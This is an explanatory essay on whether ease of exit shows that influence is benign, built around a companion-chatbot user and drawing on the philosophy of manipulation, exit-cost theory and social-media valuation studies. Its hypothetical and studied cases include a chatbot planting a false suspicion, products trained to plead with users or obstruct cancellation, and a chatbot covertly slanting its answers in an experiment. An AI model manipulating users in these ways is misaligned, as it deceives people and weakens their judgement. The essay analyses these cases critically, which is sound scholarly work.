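# Ease of Exit as a Test of Whether an AI System's Influence Is Benign

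## What the exit test claims

The exit test is a proposal for telling benign influence apart from manipulation. Influence is probably benign if the person under it can easily leave or undo it, and suspect if someone has made leaving hard. Exit here means ending an influence on oneself, whether by closing a conversation, cancelling a product or giving up a belief. The exit cost is everything a person loses or must do to get out, including effort, money, time, distress and lost ability. The idea is older than AI, but it has an obvious use there because many AI systems now advise people and keep them company, and outsiders can't easily tell how the advice affects them.

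Suppose a user named Ruth talks every night to a companion chatbot, which is built to hold a continuing personal relationship with its user. She pays for it monthly. Over the winter she has begun to take its advice, at first about recipes and sleep, and lately about whether to accept a job in another city. She enjoys the conversations and would say they do her good. A friend might still wonder whether the chatbot is helping Ruth think or influencing her in some less respectable way. The exit test replaces that question with a plainer one, which is how hard it would be for Ruth to stop.

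### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose the chatbot's replies push Ruth towards turning the job down. They might set out the rent, the commute and the salary correctly and leave her to weigh them, which is rational persuasion. They might suggest, without evidence, that her sister favours the move because she wants Ruth out of the way, which most people would call manipulation. Or the company could threaten to publish her messages if she goes, which would be coercion.

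El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They say coercion works through "irresistible incentives", while persuasion is influence that its target could at least in theory resist. Persuasion includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. They define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade that person's decision-making. They acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Long exchanges with a chatbot make this harder because the system can adjust to each reply and move a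 person in steps too small to notice, and humans review so few of the conversations.

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and some of their accounts are more compatible with the exit test than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most of these accounts into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure.

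The best-known account in the bypassing family comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. The target is not aware of how the influence works and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. On this view, the hint about the sister manipulates Ruth if she cannot easily see how it affects her opinion of the job. The account fits subliminal cues and misdirection well, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is a poor fit for nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which people call manipulation even though they usually happen openly.

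Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts by observing that ordinarily decent people, who would never steal from a friend, often manipulate one. His account belongs to the trickery family. It holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have norms. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters to the choice. Manipulating someone means trying to make these states fall short of their norms. Ruth's new suspicion of her sister is a false belief accompanied by unwarranted resentment, and it makes no difference whether she noticed the hint. Open pressure is again the hardest case to explain, because a person who gives in to nagging may hold no faulty belief and only want some peace. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover such cases. He now argues that pressure works by getting people to choose against their own better judgement,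 which is also a mistake the manipulator induces. Critics have yet to accept that pressure always works this way.

Accounts of manipulation as pressure come closest to the exit test. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early one in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced but takes it, because refusing would be awkward and might strain their relationship. The doctor has attached a penalty to refusing, which is very nearly what exit cost means. Most writers on pressure, though, hold only that some manipulation works this way, and allow for other kinds.

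*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the most useful overview of what manipulation means for AI systems. It finds that competing notions of manipulation depend on four factors, which are incentives (whether changing a person would serve the system's own objective), intent, covertness and harm. The paper's own definition uses the first three. It calls a system manipulative when the system behaves as though it had something to gain from changing a person and were doing so deliberately and in secret. Defining manipulation by behavior avoids the hard question of whether software has intentions. For example, an algorithm that tries out notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones hold users longest may well settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human designer, although no human chose them. Some philosophers say that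 such a system manipulates only in a looser sense, and others blame designers who took too little care. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks both an agreed definition of manipulation and reliable tools for measuring it.

Ease of leaving is not among the four factors, which is a large part of its appeal. An investigator has to know what Ruth is aware of to establish covertness, and somebody has to judge which of her feelings suit the situation to apply Noggle's account. But any user can count the screens Ruth has to go through to cancel her subscription.

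### What a person can exit

Ruth can leave several things. She can leave a conversation by saying goodnight and closing the app. She can leave the product by cancelling her subscription and deleting her account. She can also stop relying on the chatbot. She now runs most decisions past it, so she would have to start making them alone again or find somebody else to ask.

The test is harder to apply to a belief or a value. Her low opinion of her sister could outlast the account by years, and she can't delete it by pressing a button. To exit a belief, she would have to notice that she holds it, wonder where it came from and find grounds to revise it.

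Finally, some arrangements are collective, and no individual can exit them on their own. If the clinic in Ruth's town closes its evening telephone line because so many patients now talk to chatbots, Ruth can delete her account that same night, but the line will still be closed. Only the clinic can bring it back, perhaps after enough patients have demanded it.

How easily users can exit one of these is weak evidence of how easily they can exit the others. A company could let customers cancel in one click even if they can no longer make decisions without its product. Another could make its subscription frustrating to cancel but have no effect on what its customers think. Anyone who claims that users "can leave at any time" therefore needs to specify what they can leave.

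### Where the idea comes from

The exit test has no obvious founding text. It draws on several literatures and takes its vocabulary from the economist Albert Hirschman, who published *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* in 1970. In an encyclopedia article, *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication. A customer unhappy with a baker's bread can exit by switching bakers, use voice by complaining, or do both. The definition is broad enough to cover firms, marriages, political parties and chatbots.

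Hirschman was interested in how losing customers signals to a firm that something has gone wrong. The exit test is instead based on how hard it would be to leave, whether or not anyone does. It also extends the idea from people who are already dissatisfied to people who have no complaint. Ruth is content, but if the chatbot has been manipulating her, her contentment may be one of the effects.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied something closer to a test. *Nudge* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2008) defines a nudge as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably alters their behaviour without forbidding an option or much changing the economic incentives. The intervention must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Placing fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. According to a footnote, putting the sweets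 somewhere obscure counts as a nudge only if choosing them takes little extra attention. Much of the book's case for steering people rests on this condition, because those who dislike the direction can still choose otherwise.

The same book explains why counting the people who leave is a poor way to judge ease of exit. Thaler and Sunstein describe a strong tendency to stay with whatever option is already in place, from the ringtone on a new phone to choices with far higher stakes. Many people therefore remain in arrangements they could easily leave. A low departure rate is equally consistent with people being trapped, liking the product, or staying out of inertia.

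By 2015 the condition had become advice for designers. Thaler (2015), writing in The New York Times, gave three principles for nudging: it should be transparent and never misleading; opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with a single mouse click; and there should be good reason to think that the people nudged will be better off. Easy exit is only one of the three, so Thaler evidently did not think it was enough by itself. The boldest form of the exit test would use easy exit alone in place of all three.

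Other fields have since added to the idea. Researchers who study dark patterns, interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, have catalogued ways to make it hard for customers to leave. Consumer lawyers have written rules on cancelling subscriptions. Alignment theorists study corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to let its operators correct it or shut it down without trying to influence that decision. In this case, the operators need the exit, and they may need to stop the system itself from running.

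### The argument in four premises

Put together, these strands yield an argument:

1. People under benign influence can leave it easily.
2. Manipulation has to make leaving hard, because otherwise its targets would leave.
3. Observers can measure exit cost.
4. The measure stays informative once developers build systems to pass it.

If all four hold, measuring how hard an influence is to leave will distinguish benign influence from manipulative influence, even in systems whose makers know about the test.

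If Premise 1 holds, a good chatbot will not fail the test merely because Ruth would miss it. Premise 2 concerns detecting manipulative systems. It assumes that people who could leave a manipulator would, so the manipulator must somehow keep them from leaving. Premise 3 makes the idea into a test an evaluator could carry out, which requires a way to put clicks, fees and heartache on comparable scales, or at least to report them side by side. Premise 4 is that ease of exit will still indicate what it did before, even though a company that knows its product will face an exit test can make leaving easier.

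### Definition, evidence or duty

How much of this argument is needed depends on what the exit test is for. Its most ambitious version defines manipulation as influence that is hard to leave. A definition has to hold in every case, and awkward cases are easy to find. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation may mention its 90 per cent survival rate and leave out the 10 per cent death rate. The patient can still decline just as easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether the surgeon is manipulating the patient, which they would have no reason to do if manipulation just meant influence that is hard to leave.

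A more modest version treats exit cost as evidence. This fits well with the philosophers who doubt that manipulation has a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lack of transparency, none of which an influence must have to count. Exit cost could be one more indicator of that sort. Its worth would then depend on two rates: how often manipulative influence is hard to leave, and how often benign influence is. In the usual notation for updating on evidence,

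odds of manipulation after finding a hard exit = odds before × P(hard exit | manipulative) / P(hard exit | benign).

Premise 2 is that the top of the fraction is large, and premise 1 is that the bottom is small. The test depends heavily on both, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 10 of 100 influences are manipulative, and 9 of those 10 are hard to leave, as are 9 of the 90 benign ones. A hard exit then raises the chance of manipulation from 10 per cent to 50, and an easy exit lowers it to about 1 per cent. If 27 of the benign influences are hard to leave instead, because people grow fond of good things, a hard exit raises the chance only to 25 per cent. If the number stays at 9 but half of the manipulative influences are easy to leave, an easy exit lowers the chance only to about 6 per cent, which would give Ruth's friend little reassurance.

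The last version is a duty on designers to keep exit easy for the people they set out to influence. Thaler's one-click principle is an example, and it can stand even if premise 2 is false. A regulator could require Ruth's chatbot company to make cancellation easy without taking a view on whether the chatbot manipulates her, on the ground that people should be able to stop paying for what they no longer want. Enforcement would still need premise 3, since someone has to check compliance. Once the law requires every company to offer a one-click exit, manipulative companies will have the button as well as honest ones, so Ruth's friend will learn much less from finding it on Ruth's screen.

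## Exit costs and which of them count

Premise 1, that people under benign influence can leave it easily, is false as it stands. A patient who leaves her doctor of twenty years loses someone who knows her history. The better a friendship was, the more it hurts to lose, and a carpenter who gives up a good saw works more slowly without it. Nobody would call the doctor, the friend or the saw manipulative for that reason. A product also becomes harder to leave whenever it improves. If Ruth's chatbot started helping her sleep, she would lose more by cancelling, and a test that only added up her losses would rate the chatbot as more suspicious.

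A high total exit cost therefore proves nothing by itself. The premise can hold only if some exit costs count against the influencer and others don't.

### Four kinds of exit cost

Ruth's exit cost has four parts. Forgone benefit is the loss of something good, such as conversations she enjoys. Switching cost is the ordinary effort of moving to an alternative, which nobody created to keep her. For example, she would have to learn a new app and explain her family to it again. Obstruction is difficulty the company adds when she tries to leave, such as extra screens or a message about how much the chatbot will miss her. Dependence is difficulty in leaving that grows through use. Ruth may have become attached to the chatbot, lost the habit of deciding things alone, or let friendships lapse.

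Two products can have the same total exit cost but differ in important ways. The figures below, for two companion chatbots, A and B, are invented. Each is the monthly payment that would compensate a user for one part of what they lose by leaving. The figures exclude the subscription fee and spread one-off costs over a year.

| Part of the exit cost | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone benefit | $45 | $10 |
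| Switching cost | $10 | $10 |
| Obstruction | $0 | $15 |
| Dependence | $5 | $25 |
| Total | $60 | $60 |

Users of A and users of B would each want $60 a month to quit. Most of that sum would compensate A's users for losing good company, but B's users mainly for the obstruction and dependence that came with using it. If B's maker removed both, its users would want only $20 and would lose nothing they value. The same changes would lower the figure for A by only $5, and its maker could lower it much further only by making A worse.

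Separating forgone benefit from the other parts takes a comparison with a third person, the Ruth who never signed up and has long since settled into some other way of spending her evenings:

exit cost = (using it − never having started) + (never having started − having left)

Each term stands for how well off Ruth would be in that situation. The first bracket is the forgone benefit, meaning what the product does for her. The second is how much worse off she would be after leaving than if she had never begun, and it contains the other three parts. For A the brackets are $45 and $15, and for B they are $10 and $50. The first bracket can be negative. For example, a smoker may wish never to have started and still suffer badly on quitting. If the first bracket is −$20 and the second is $80, the total is again $60.

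### What leavers may fairly be made to lose

Political philosophers have argued for decades about exit costs, meaning what people lose by leaving a group, mostly in connection with religious and cultural minorities. Some liberals would let such groups treat their members unequally as long as the members are free to leave. How well that freedom protects members depends on how much they would lose by leaving. Leaving always involves some loss, and the political theorist Jacob Levy remarks that a culture people could leave without loss would not be a culture at all.

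In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the philosopher Brian Barry sorted these costs by whether a liberal state may do anything about them. Anne Phillips explains the division in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007). Intrinsic costs come with the loss of membership itself. An excommunicated Catholic may suffer terribly, but the state could spare her only by taking over the Church's right to decide who belongs to it. Associative costs come from choices that a liberal state must leave to other people. For instance, no court can make parents speak to a daughter who marries outside the faith. External costs are those a group has no right to impose, such as having a former member sacked from a job unrelated to religion. The state can forbid these or order compensation.

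Barry states the underlying principle in a chapter reprinted in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003). A group may make membership conditional on obeying its rules, but it may not inflict "gratuitous losses" on people who leave. Barry also complains that defenders of a right to exit seldom insist that people be able to use it, and cites a precedent from the Reformation. The Peace of Augsburg gave subjects who rejected their prince's religion a right to emigrate, but only after they paid off their debts to the prince, which some could not afford to do.

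Most of Ruth's costs fit easily into Barry's scheme. Losing the conversations is an intrinsic cost. If she has made friends in a forum for the chatbot's users and they drop her when she quits, that is an associative cost. A fee for deleting her account would be an external cost. A plea from the chatbot itself is harder to classify. If a human friend begged Ruth to stay, Barry would have to call her discomfort an associative cost, because friends are free to be hurt and to show it. But when a company trains its product to plead, nobody's freedom of association is at stake. Barry's reason for tolerating the cost therefore doesn't apply, and the plea is an external cost, like the fee.

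Phillips objects that Barry starts by asking whether people can really leave but ends by asking whether the exit cost is fair. Excommunication is an almost incalculable loss for a devout Catholic, yet Barry cannot call it excessive because the Church may legitimately impose it. He then has little to say about whether such a person is free to leave. This seems right as a criticism of a theory of freedom, but the exit test is meant to judge the influencer, and for that purpose it is more useful to ask about fairness.

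### Kukathas and Okin on the right to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that cost has nothing to do with freedom to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) he sets only two conditions for that freedom. The group must have no legal power to hold its members, and they must have somewhere else to go. He imagines being a chief executive whose company offers him a billion dollars not to leave for a university post. Leaving has become extremely expensive, but it would be odd to say that he is no longer free to do it. Cost can affect the decision, he writes, but "has no bearing on the individual's freedom to take it". Kukathas admits that his rule would permit groups that do serious harm, including some that leave children illiterate. He adds that people do leave such groups, and that they are often the members who seem most vulnerable and rarely those with the standing of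 Amish elders.

Phillips replies that the example works because the cost is money the executive never had. A daughter who refuses the husband her parents have chosen faces a different kind of loss, because she may have to stop thinking of herself as a good daughter. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, agrees with Kukathas that a liberal society should tolerate illiberal associations, but holds that exit must be a real option, and that in modern Western countries this requires at least that everyone be educated.

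Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, raised a deeper objection in a 2002 article. She argued that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to, and may not see leaving as desirable or even imaginable. A girl brought up to believe that she matters less than her brothers will put up with worse treatment than they would. Her right to leave does little for her if she never thinks of using it, and her staying is poor evidence that she consents. Phillips accepts that upbringing can work this way but doubts that it explains forced marriage. Young people under pressure to marry generally know that they don't want the spouse on offer, but they stay because the alternative is to lose their family.

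Kukathas would say that Ruth is free to go, since no one can stop her and she could turn to other chatbots or other people. On his view, her distress at the thought of cancelling might explain why she stays, but it would not make her less free, and if she stays we should assume that she accepts the arrangement. Okin would ask how Ruth became someone who stays. The answer is fairly reassuring, because Ruth was an adult with her own habits and opinions before she opened the app, and she can remember managing without it.

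Okin's worry applies much better to a niece of Ruth's who has had a companion chatbot since she was seven and has never settled a quarrel without consulting it. She may be able to delete the account with one tap but never think of doing so. An evaluator who counted taps would record an easy exit. An evaluator who asked how upset she would be to leave might record the same, because she has nothing to compare her present life with. Ben-Porath (2010) argues in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* that rights of exit should come with ways into the wider society. For the niece, that would mean having people she could turn to and some practice in turning to them.

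One possible answer to Okin is to let people try life outside before they decide, roughly as the Amish do. At 16, Amish children begin rumspringa, a year or more when church rules do not bind them and they can try cars, electricity and alcohol. They then choose whether to be baptised. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults?*, argues that those who would tolerate the Amish underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while those who would reform them underestimate how much the state would have to intervene to provide one. Mazie considers the exit option "deeply flawed" as the litmus test for how a liberal society should treat such groups. If a year outside is not enough to give an Amish teenager a meaningful exit, a free choice of phone settings is unlikely to give the niece one.

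### Paying people to quit

Economists have also run trial exits from social media and put prices on them, usually to measure how much good a free service does. A buyer who would have paid $50 for something that cost $20 gains $30 in consumer surplus. Facebook's users pay nothing, so researchers ask them how much money they would want for giving it up.

Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, offered people a choice between keeping a digital service and being paid a stated sum to give it up. They enforced some of the choices so that participants had a reason to answer honestly. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month. The median answer for a year without any search engine was $17,530. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat these sums as the value of the service to its users. This is plausible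 for search engines, because a person who couldn't search the web would be badly off, even though closing the page is easy. A test based only on the total exit cost would therefore rank search engines among the most suspect products.

In *How much is social media worth?*, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018) ran auctions in which each participant named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their Facebook account. The lowest bidder won and received the second-lowest bid. Because the winner's own bid did not set the payment, nobody gained by exaggerating. In the first auction, 122 Facebook users at a college in the American Midwest bid for several periods off Facebook. The average bid was $38.83 for a week and $1.84 for an hour. A user gives up almost nothing by leaving Facebook for an hour but still has to deactivate the account and prove it, so Corrigan and colleagues subtracted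 the one-hour bid from the longer bids to remove the hassle. This separates forgone benefit from other parts of exit cost on a small scale, and it suggests that hassle was a small part of the total for Facebook at the time.

The other auctions were for a whole year:

| Participants | Average bid | Median bid |
|---|---|---|
| Students at a large university | $2,076 | $200 |
| Adults from a college town | $1,139 | $100 |
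| Online workers | $1,921 | $100 |

Corrigan and colleagues conclude that Facebook brings its users large benefits, worth over $240 billion a year in the United States alone. A minority with very high bids accounts for much of that figure, as the gap between the average and median bids shows. Of the 133 students, 41 declined to name any price for giving up Facebook, and the researchers excluded them along with everyone who bid more than $50,000. That is reasonable for estimating an average, but someone studying ease of exit would want to interview those 41 first. They may love Facebook, feel unable to do without it, or distrust the experiment, and their refusal to bid doesn't show which.

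Bids also depended on the alternatives available. Students who often used Facebook to invite people to events asked for more than others, while those who often posted photos asked for less. Corrigan and colleagues point out that students could also share photos elsewhere, notably on Instagram. People with fewer alternatives thus ask for more to give up the same service, even if it does no more for them.

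Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, also measured what happened to people who left. They asked Facebook users how much money they would want to give up the site for four weeks, then randomly assigned about 1,700 who would accept less than $102 either to leave for that sum or to carry on. The four weeks ended with the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their wellbeing rose slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook less than the control group, and they asked for less money to give it up again.

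These people had demanded compensation for a change that left them, on average, a little happier, which suggests that the payment measures more than what Facebook does for them. Some of it may have reflected habit, or a wrong guess about life without Facebook that a month away corrected. But people also care about things other than wellbeing, and someone may reasonably want to follow the news or keep up with distant cousins even if it lowers their mood. Allcott and colleagues seem to have changed their minds about how much weight to give the result. In an earlier abstract, they judged that any tendency to overvalue Facebook was probably minor next to the large surplus it creates, while in the published one they warn that traditional measures may overstate that surplus. The experiment also excluded everyone who wanted more than $102, and any users who found it very hard to leave would probably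 be in that group.

### When everyone would rather leave together

All of these studies asked people to leave while everybody else stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked college students about leaving TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, either alone or along with their fellow students. Real payments depended on the answers. In the 2023 working paper, which drew on more than 1,000 students, TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave alone, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10.

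Compared with now, a TikTok user would be $59 worse off if she left alone but $28 better off if all her fellow students left too. Being the only one off TikTok is therefore $87 worse for her than nobody being on it. For Instagram, the difference is $57. TikTok's popularity has made life without it worse, because people who abstain miss the jokes and the plans. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning that active users of a product would prefer it not to exist.

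The payment a person would want for quitting a service is ambiguous. It measures how much better using the service is for them than having left it, and that difference grows if using it gets better or if leaving gets worse. A student who wants $59 to give up TikTok may be getting $59 worth of pleasure or avoiding $59 worth of loneliness. Researchers can distinguish the two only by asking about a third situation, such as a month away, a life in which the person never joined, or a world in which nobody did.

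The trap also shows a limit of the four-part split. The abstaining student is lonely because of what everyone else is doing. Obstruction doesn't cause her loneliness, and her own use need not have caused it either, since a newcomer who had never opened the app would be lonely too. Chatbots could produce the same effect. If Ruth's friends all took their troubles to chatbots and became worse at listening to each other, she would want more money to give up her chatbot, even though it had not improved. She would also want more if the clinic closed its evening telephone line, for the same reason.

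### A narrower premise

To judge the influencer, the exit test has to exclude costs that aren't the influencer's fault. Forgone benefits don't count against the influencer, and neither do switching costs if they are only the ordinary effort of moving. But if a company refuses to let Ruth take her own chat history with her, some of her effort in moving is due to the company's obstruction.

Obstruction counts. It is the closest thing in a product to Barry's gratuitous losses, since the user gets nothing in exchange for it. A confirmation screen that keeps Ruth from accidentally deleting two years of messages is an exception, but a second and third screen would not help her.

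Dependence counts against an influencer only if they could have avoided it, or made it much smaller, at little loss to the person. Some dependence is part of something good. A widower may be worse off for years than if he had never met his wife, and nobody blames her for that. But if one physiotherapist teaches a patient exercises and sees her less each month, while another relieves a patient's pain for a week at a time with massage and never mentions exercises, the second patient has reason to complain even if both feel equally well this week. Deciding whether dependence counts means comparing what the influencer did with what else they could have done, which will often be a matter of judgement. For example, a chatbot that drafts Ruth's difficult emails saves her time because she no longer writes them herself, so reducing her dependence would also reduce the benefit.

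Premise 1 then becomes the claim that people under benign influence meet no obstruction when they leave and have not become dependent in ways the influencer could have avoided. This is much easier to believe than the original, and it makes a hard exit better evidence of manipulation. In the earlier invented case, 27 benign influences were hard to leave. If 18 of them were hard to leave only because people liked them, the narrower measure would exclude those 18, and finding a hard exit would raise the chance of manipulation to 50 per cent instead of 25.

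The improvement weakens premise 3, because a single payment lumps all four parts together and can no longer serve as the measure. An evaluator can find much of the obstruction by going through the cancellation screens, but to find avoidable dependence, they have to compare Ruth with people who never started and with users of a chatbot built differently. Even then, the verdict concerns only the chatbot's maker. A user caught in a collective trap, or dependent in a way that no design could have prevented, may still need help to get out.

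## Influence that is easy to resist and influence that is easy to undo

Premise 2, that manipulators must make leaving hard or lose their targets, is plausible for subscriptions. A gym that misled its customers about its classes can keep collecting their fees only if cancelling is a nuisance. But Ruth's low opinion of her sister can last even when leaving is easy.

For beliefs and values, "easy to leave" can mean two things. The first is easy resistibility, which is whether Ruth could have noticed the hint about her sister and easily declined to follow it. The second is reversibility, which is whether she could now return to her earlier opinion, and how hard that would be. An influence can have either property without the other. Ruth could easily refuse a tattoo, for example, but would have trouble removing one. She can't stop an advertising jingle from getting stuck in her head, but it will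 fade within days.

### What makes an influence easy to resist

Thaler and Sunstein required nudges to be easy to avoid but admitted that they had no clear definition of "easily avoided". De Marco observes that writers on nudging often mention resistibility and rarely explain what it is for a nudge to be easy to resist. Saghai (2013), in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, is an exception. He calls an influence easily resistible if its target can effortlessly oppose the pressure to do something when she doesn't want to do it. This requires three things:

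1. She can become aware of the pressure.
2. She can hold back the response it has triggered.
3. Nothing about the influence or her circumstances seriously undermines those two abilities. Time pressure, stress, fatigue and deference to authority all can.

Placing fruit at eye level passes Saghai's test of whether influence is easy to resist, because a customer who came for cake can notice that she is reaching for an apple and stop. A television drug advert fails in Saghai's example, where a flat voice reads out the side effects over pictures of butterflies and happy people. Deception also fails, because people who expect the truth from a speaker cannot easily reject what they hear. Saghai discusses an experiment in which an investigator gave people a false memory of having loved asparagus as children. They then wanted to eat more of it and would pay more for it. The investigator took away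 none of their options, and presumably they could leave whenever they liked, but Saghai still counts them as substantially under the investigator's control.

Critics have questioned the requirement of awareness. De Marco and Douglas describe a diner, Liliana, whom Giovanni secretly nudges towards the chocolate pudding. She feels tempted, remembers her diet and takes the salad. De Marco and Douglas conclude that she easily resisted a nudge she could not easily have detected. This seems right, but Saghai's account may survive it. In his reply to his first critics, he described the two abilities as recognising a conflict between one's goals and resolving it. Liliana does both, although she knows nothing about Giovanni.

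Another dispute is about whose ability to resist influence counts. For policies aimed at a whole group, Saghai considers the average member, while *Shifting the concept of nudge*, one of the replies to him, focuses on the particular target. The difference matters for a chatbot because the same user may talk to it when rested at noon and when exhausted at three in the morning. When exhausted, that user may find it hard to resist an influence that most users could easily resist.

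Saghai also limits his criterion in a way that matters for the exit test. An influencer may work against what someone wants or help her do what she already wants. But if she has no relevant preference, the influencer may create one. She then has no contrary wish that would lead her to resist, and Saghai says the criterion doesn't apply. Much of what a companion chatbot could teach Ruth's seven-year-old niece would involve preferences she doesn't yet have.

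### Values that a person cannot shed

The philosopher Alfred Mele has studied the harder problem of getting rid of a value once it is in place. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he calls a value practically unsheddable if a person's psychology leaves them no real option of losing it. A parent's love for a child is usually like this. Mele's best-known example shows why such values are not necessarily suspect. Ann is a philosopher who has come to care about her work above almost everything else through years of her own choices. Beth is an equally gifted colleague with wider interests. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her a copy of Ann's.

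Ann and Beth now hold the same values and would find them equally hard to lose. On Mele's account, only Ann holds them autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. An evaluator who measured only ease of exit would get the same result for both women.

In the opposite case, Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values she never chose, but she can shed any of them as easily as other people can refrain from acting on a resistible desire. Mele argues that, other things being equal, nothing prevents her from holding her values autonomously. This is about as close as the philosophical literature comes to an exit test for values, because her ability to shed them easily makes up for not having chosen them.

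Ammann argues that realistic models of human values treat them as malleable, but people, unlike Athena, can't usually change a value by deciding to. Even Athena would have to use some of her values to judge whether to keep the others. If someone had designed the whole set so that each value supported the rest, she might examine them all and keep every one.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed a test that depends on the history of a person's desire, not on whether she can lose it. He asks whether she would have resisted the desire's development if she had attended to how it was coming about. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may inhibit it. Ann passes this test even though she could never stop caring about her work. Ruth's distrust of her sister fails if she would have rejected it on seeing that it came from an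 unsupported hint. Beth is harder to judge because she would surely have objected before the brainwashing but may be delighted with her productivity afterwards. Christman therefore needs the condition that nothing inhibits reflection, and someone has to decide whether Beth's new outlook violates it.

### Five hard cases

The five cases below test premise 2 against both notions. Most people would probably share the judgements in the last column.

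| Case | Easy to resist? | Easy to undo? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A salesman's lie leads to one purchase | No | Yes, once the buyer learns of the lie | Yes |
| A convert, recruited by deceit, is content to stay | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| A good school educates a child | Often the criterion doesn't apply | No | No |
| A chatbot secretly slants its answers | Not usually | Probably, once the user knows | Yes |
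| An X-ray convinces a patient that her wrist is broken | She can assess the evidence | No | No |

The salesman falsely tells Ruth that the price of a sofa will double tomorrow. She buys it and never sees him again. The shop accepts returns for thirty days, so she could easily undo the purchase, but she has no reason to. Premise 2 assumes that manipulation takes time, but the lie led Ruth to buy the sofa before she left the shop, so the salesman never needed to keep her from leaving.

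The convert joined a religious community after a weekend retreat at which the recruiters hid who they were and let him sleep very little. Three years later he is happy. He has kept his flat, his savings and his old friends, and nobody would shun him for leaving. According to premise 2 he should leave, since nothing stops him, but the recruiters changed whether he wants to. If he learned about their methods, he might say he was grateful. His gratitude would be good evidence that the life suits him, but much weaker evidence that the recruiters' methods were benign, because those methods helped make him someone who would be grateful for them.

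Education is the reverse of this. A child who has learned to read can't look at a street sign without reading it, and no one could undo that. Her teachers also gave her tastes and standards before she had any of her own to set against them, so Saghai's criterion often doesn't apply. The influence is legitimate partly because it benefits her and partly because it gives her the means to question it, including by reading books her teachers would have disliked.

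In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence in a real product. They built a general-purpose chatbot, had 3,160 American registered voters use it for four weeks, and then split them at random into three groups. For the next eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against each user's view.

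The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, those effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Hidden persuasion was weak partly because it had to stay hidden, so four in ten people assigned to it never encountered an argument about basic income.

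Users of the slanted chatbot found it slightly more biased and were slightly less inclined to keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations, but they sent roughly as many messages as the other users. The researchers paid them to have ten conversations a week, so the experiment can't show what unpaid users would do. It does suggest that people may partly notice an influence and still keep using a product, even if it does nothing to retain them.

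Ruth thought she had a sprain until a radiologist showed her the fracture on an X-ray. She can't go back to her old belief, and no honest argument would persuade her to. As Saghai notes, calling an argument irresistible means that its reasons are good, not that the person presenting it exerts irresistible pressure. Ruth would also stop believing in the fracture at once if the hospital told her that it had mixed up two patients' images. For beliefs, then, easy exit should mean that the person would respond to new evidence, not that she could believe something else whenever she liked.

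Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim, but a narrower version is defensible. Manipulators have to make leaving hard if they need their target's continued cooperation and the target is likely to find out and object. This describes many subscriptions, but not one-off lies, hidden slants or changes to what people want. In those cases, an easy exit should reassure Ruth's friend very little.

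### How long AI persuasion lasts

An influence that fades by itself is in one sense easy to exit, because the person only has to wait. Most experiments cannot show whether AI persuasion fades. *Talk2AI* (2026), which presents a dataset of conversations in which people discussed one topic with a chatbot over four weeks, notes that researchers often measure only the shift right after a single exchange.

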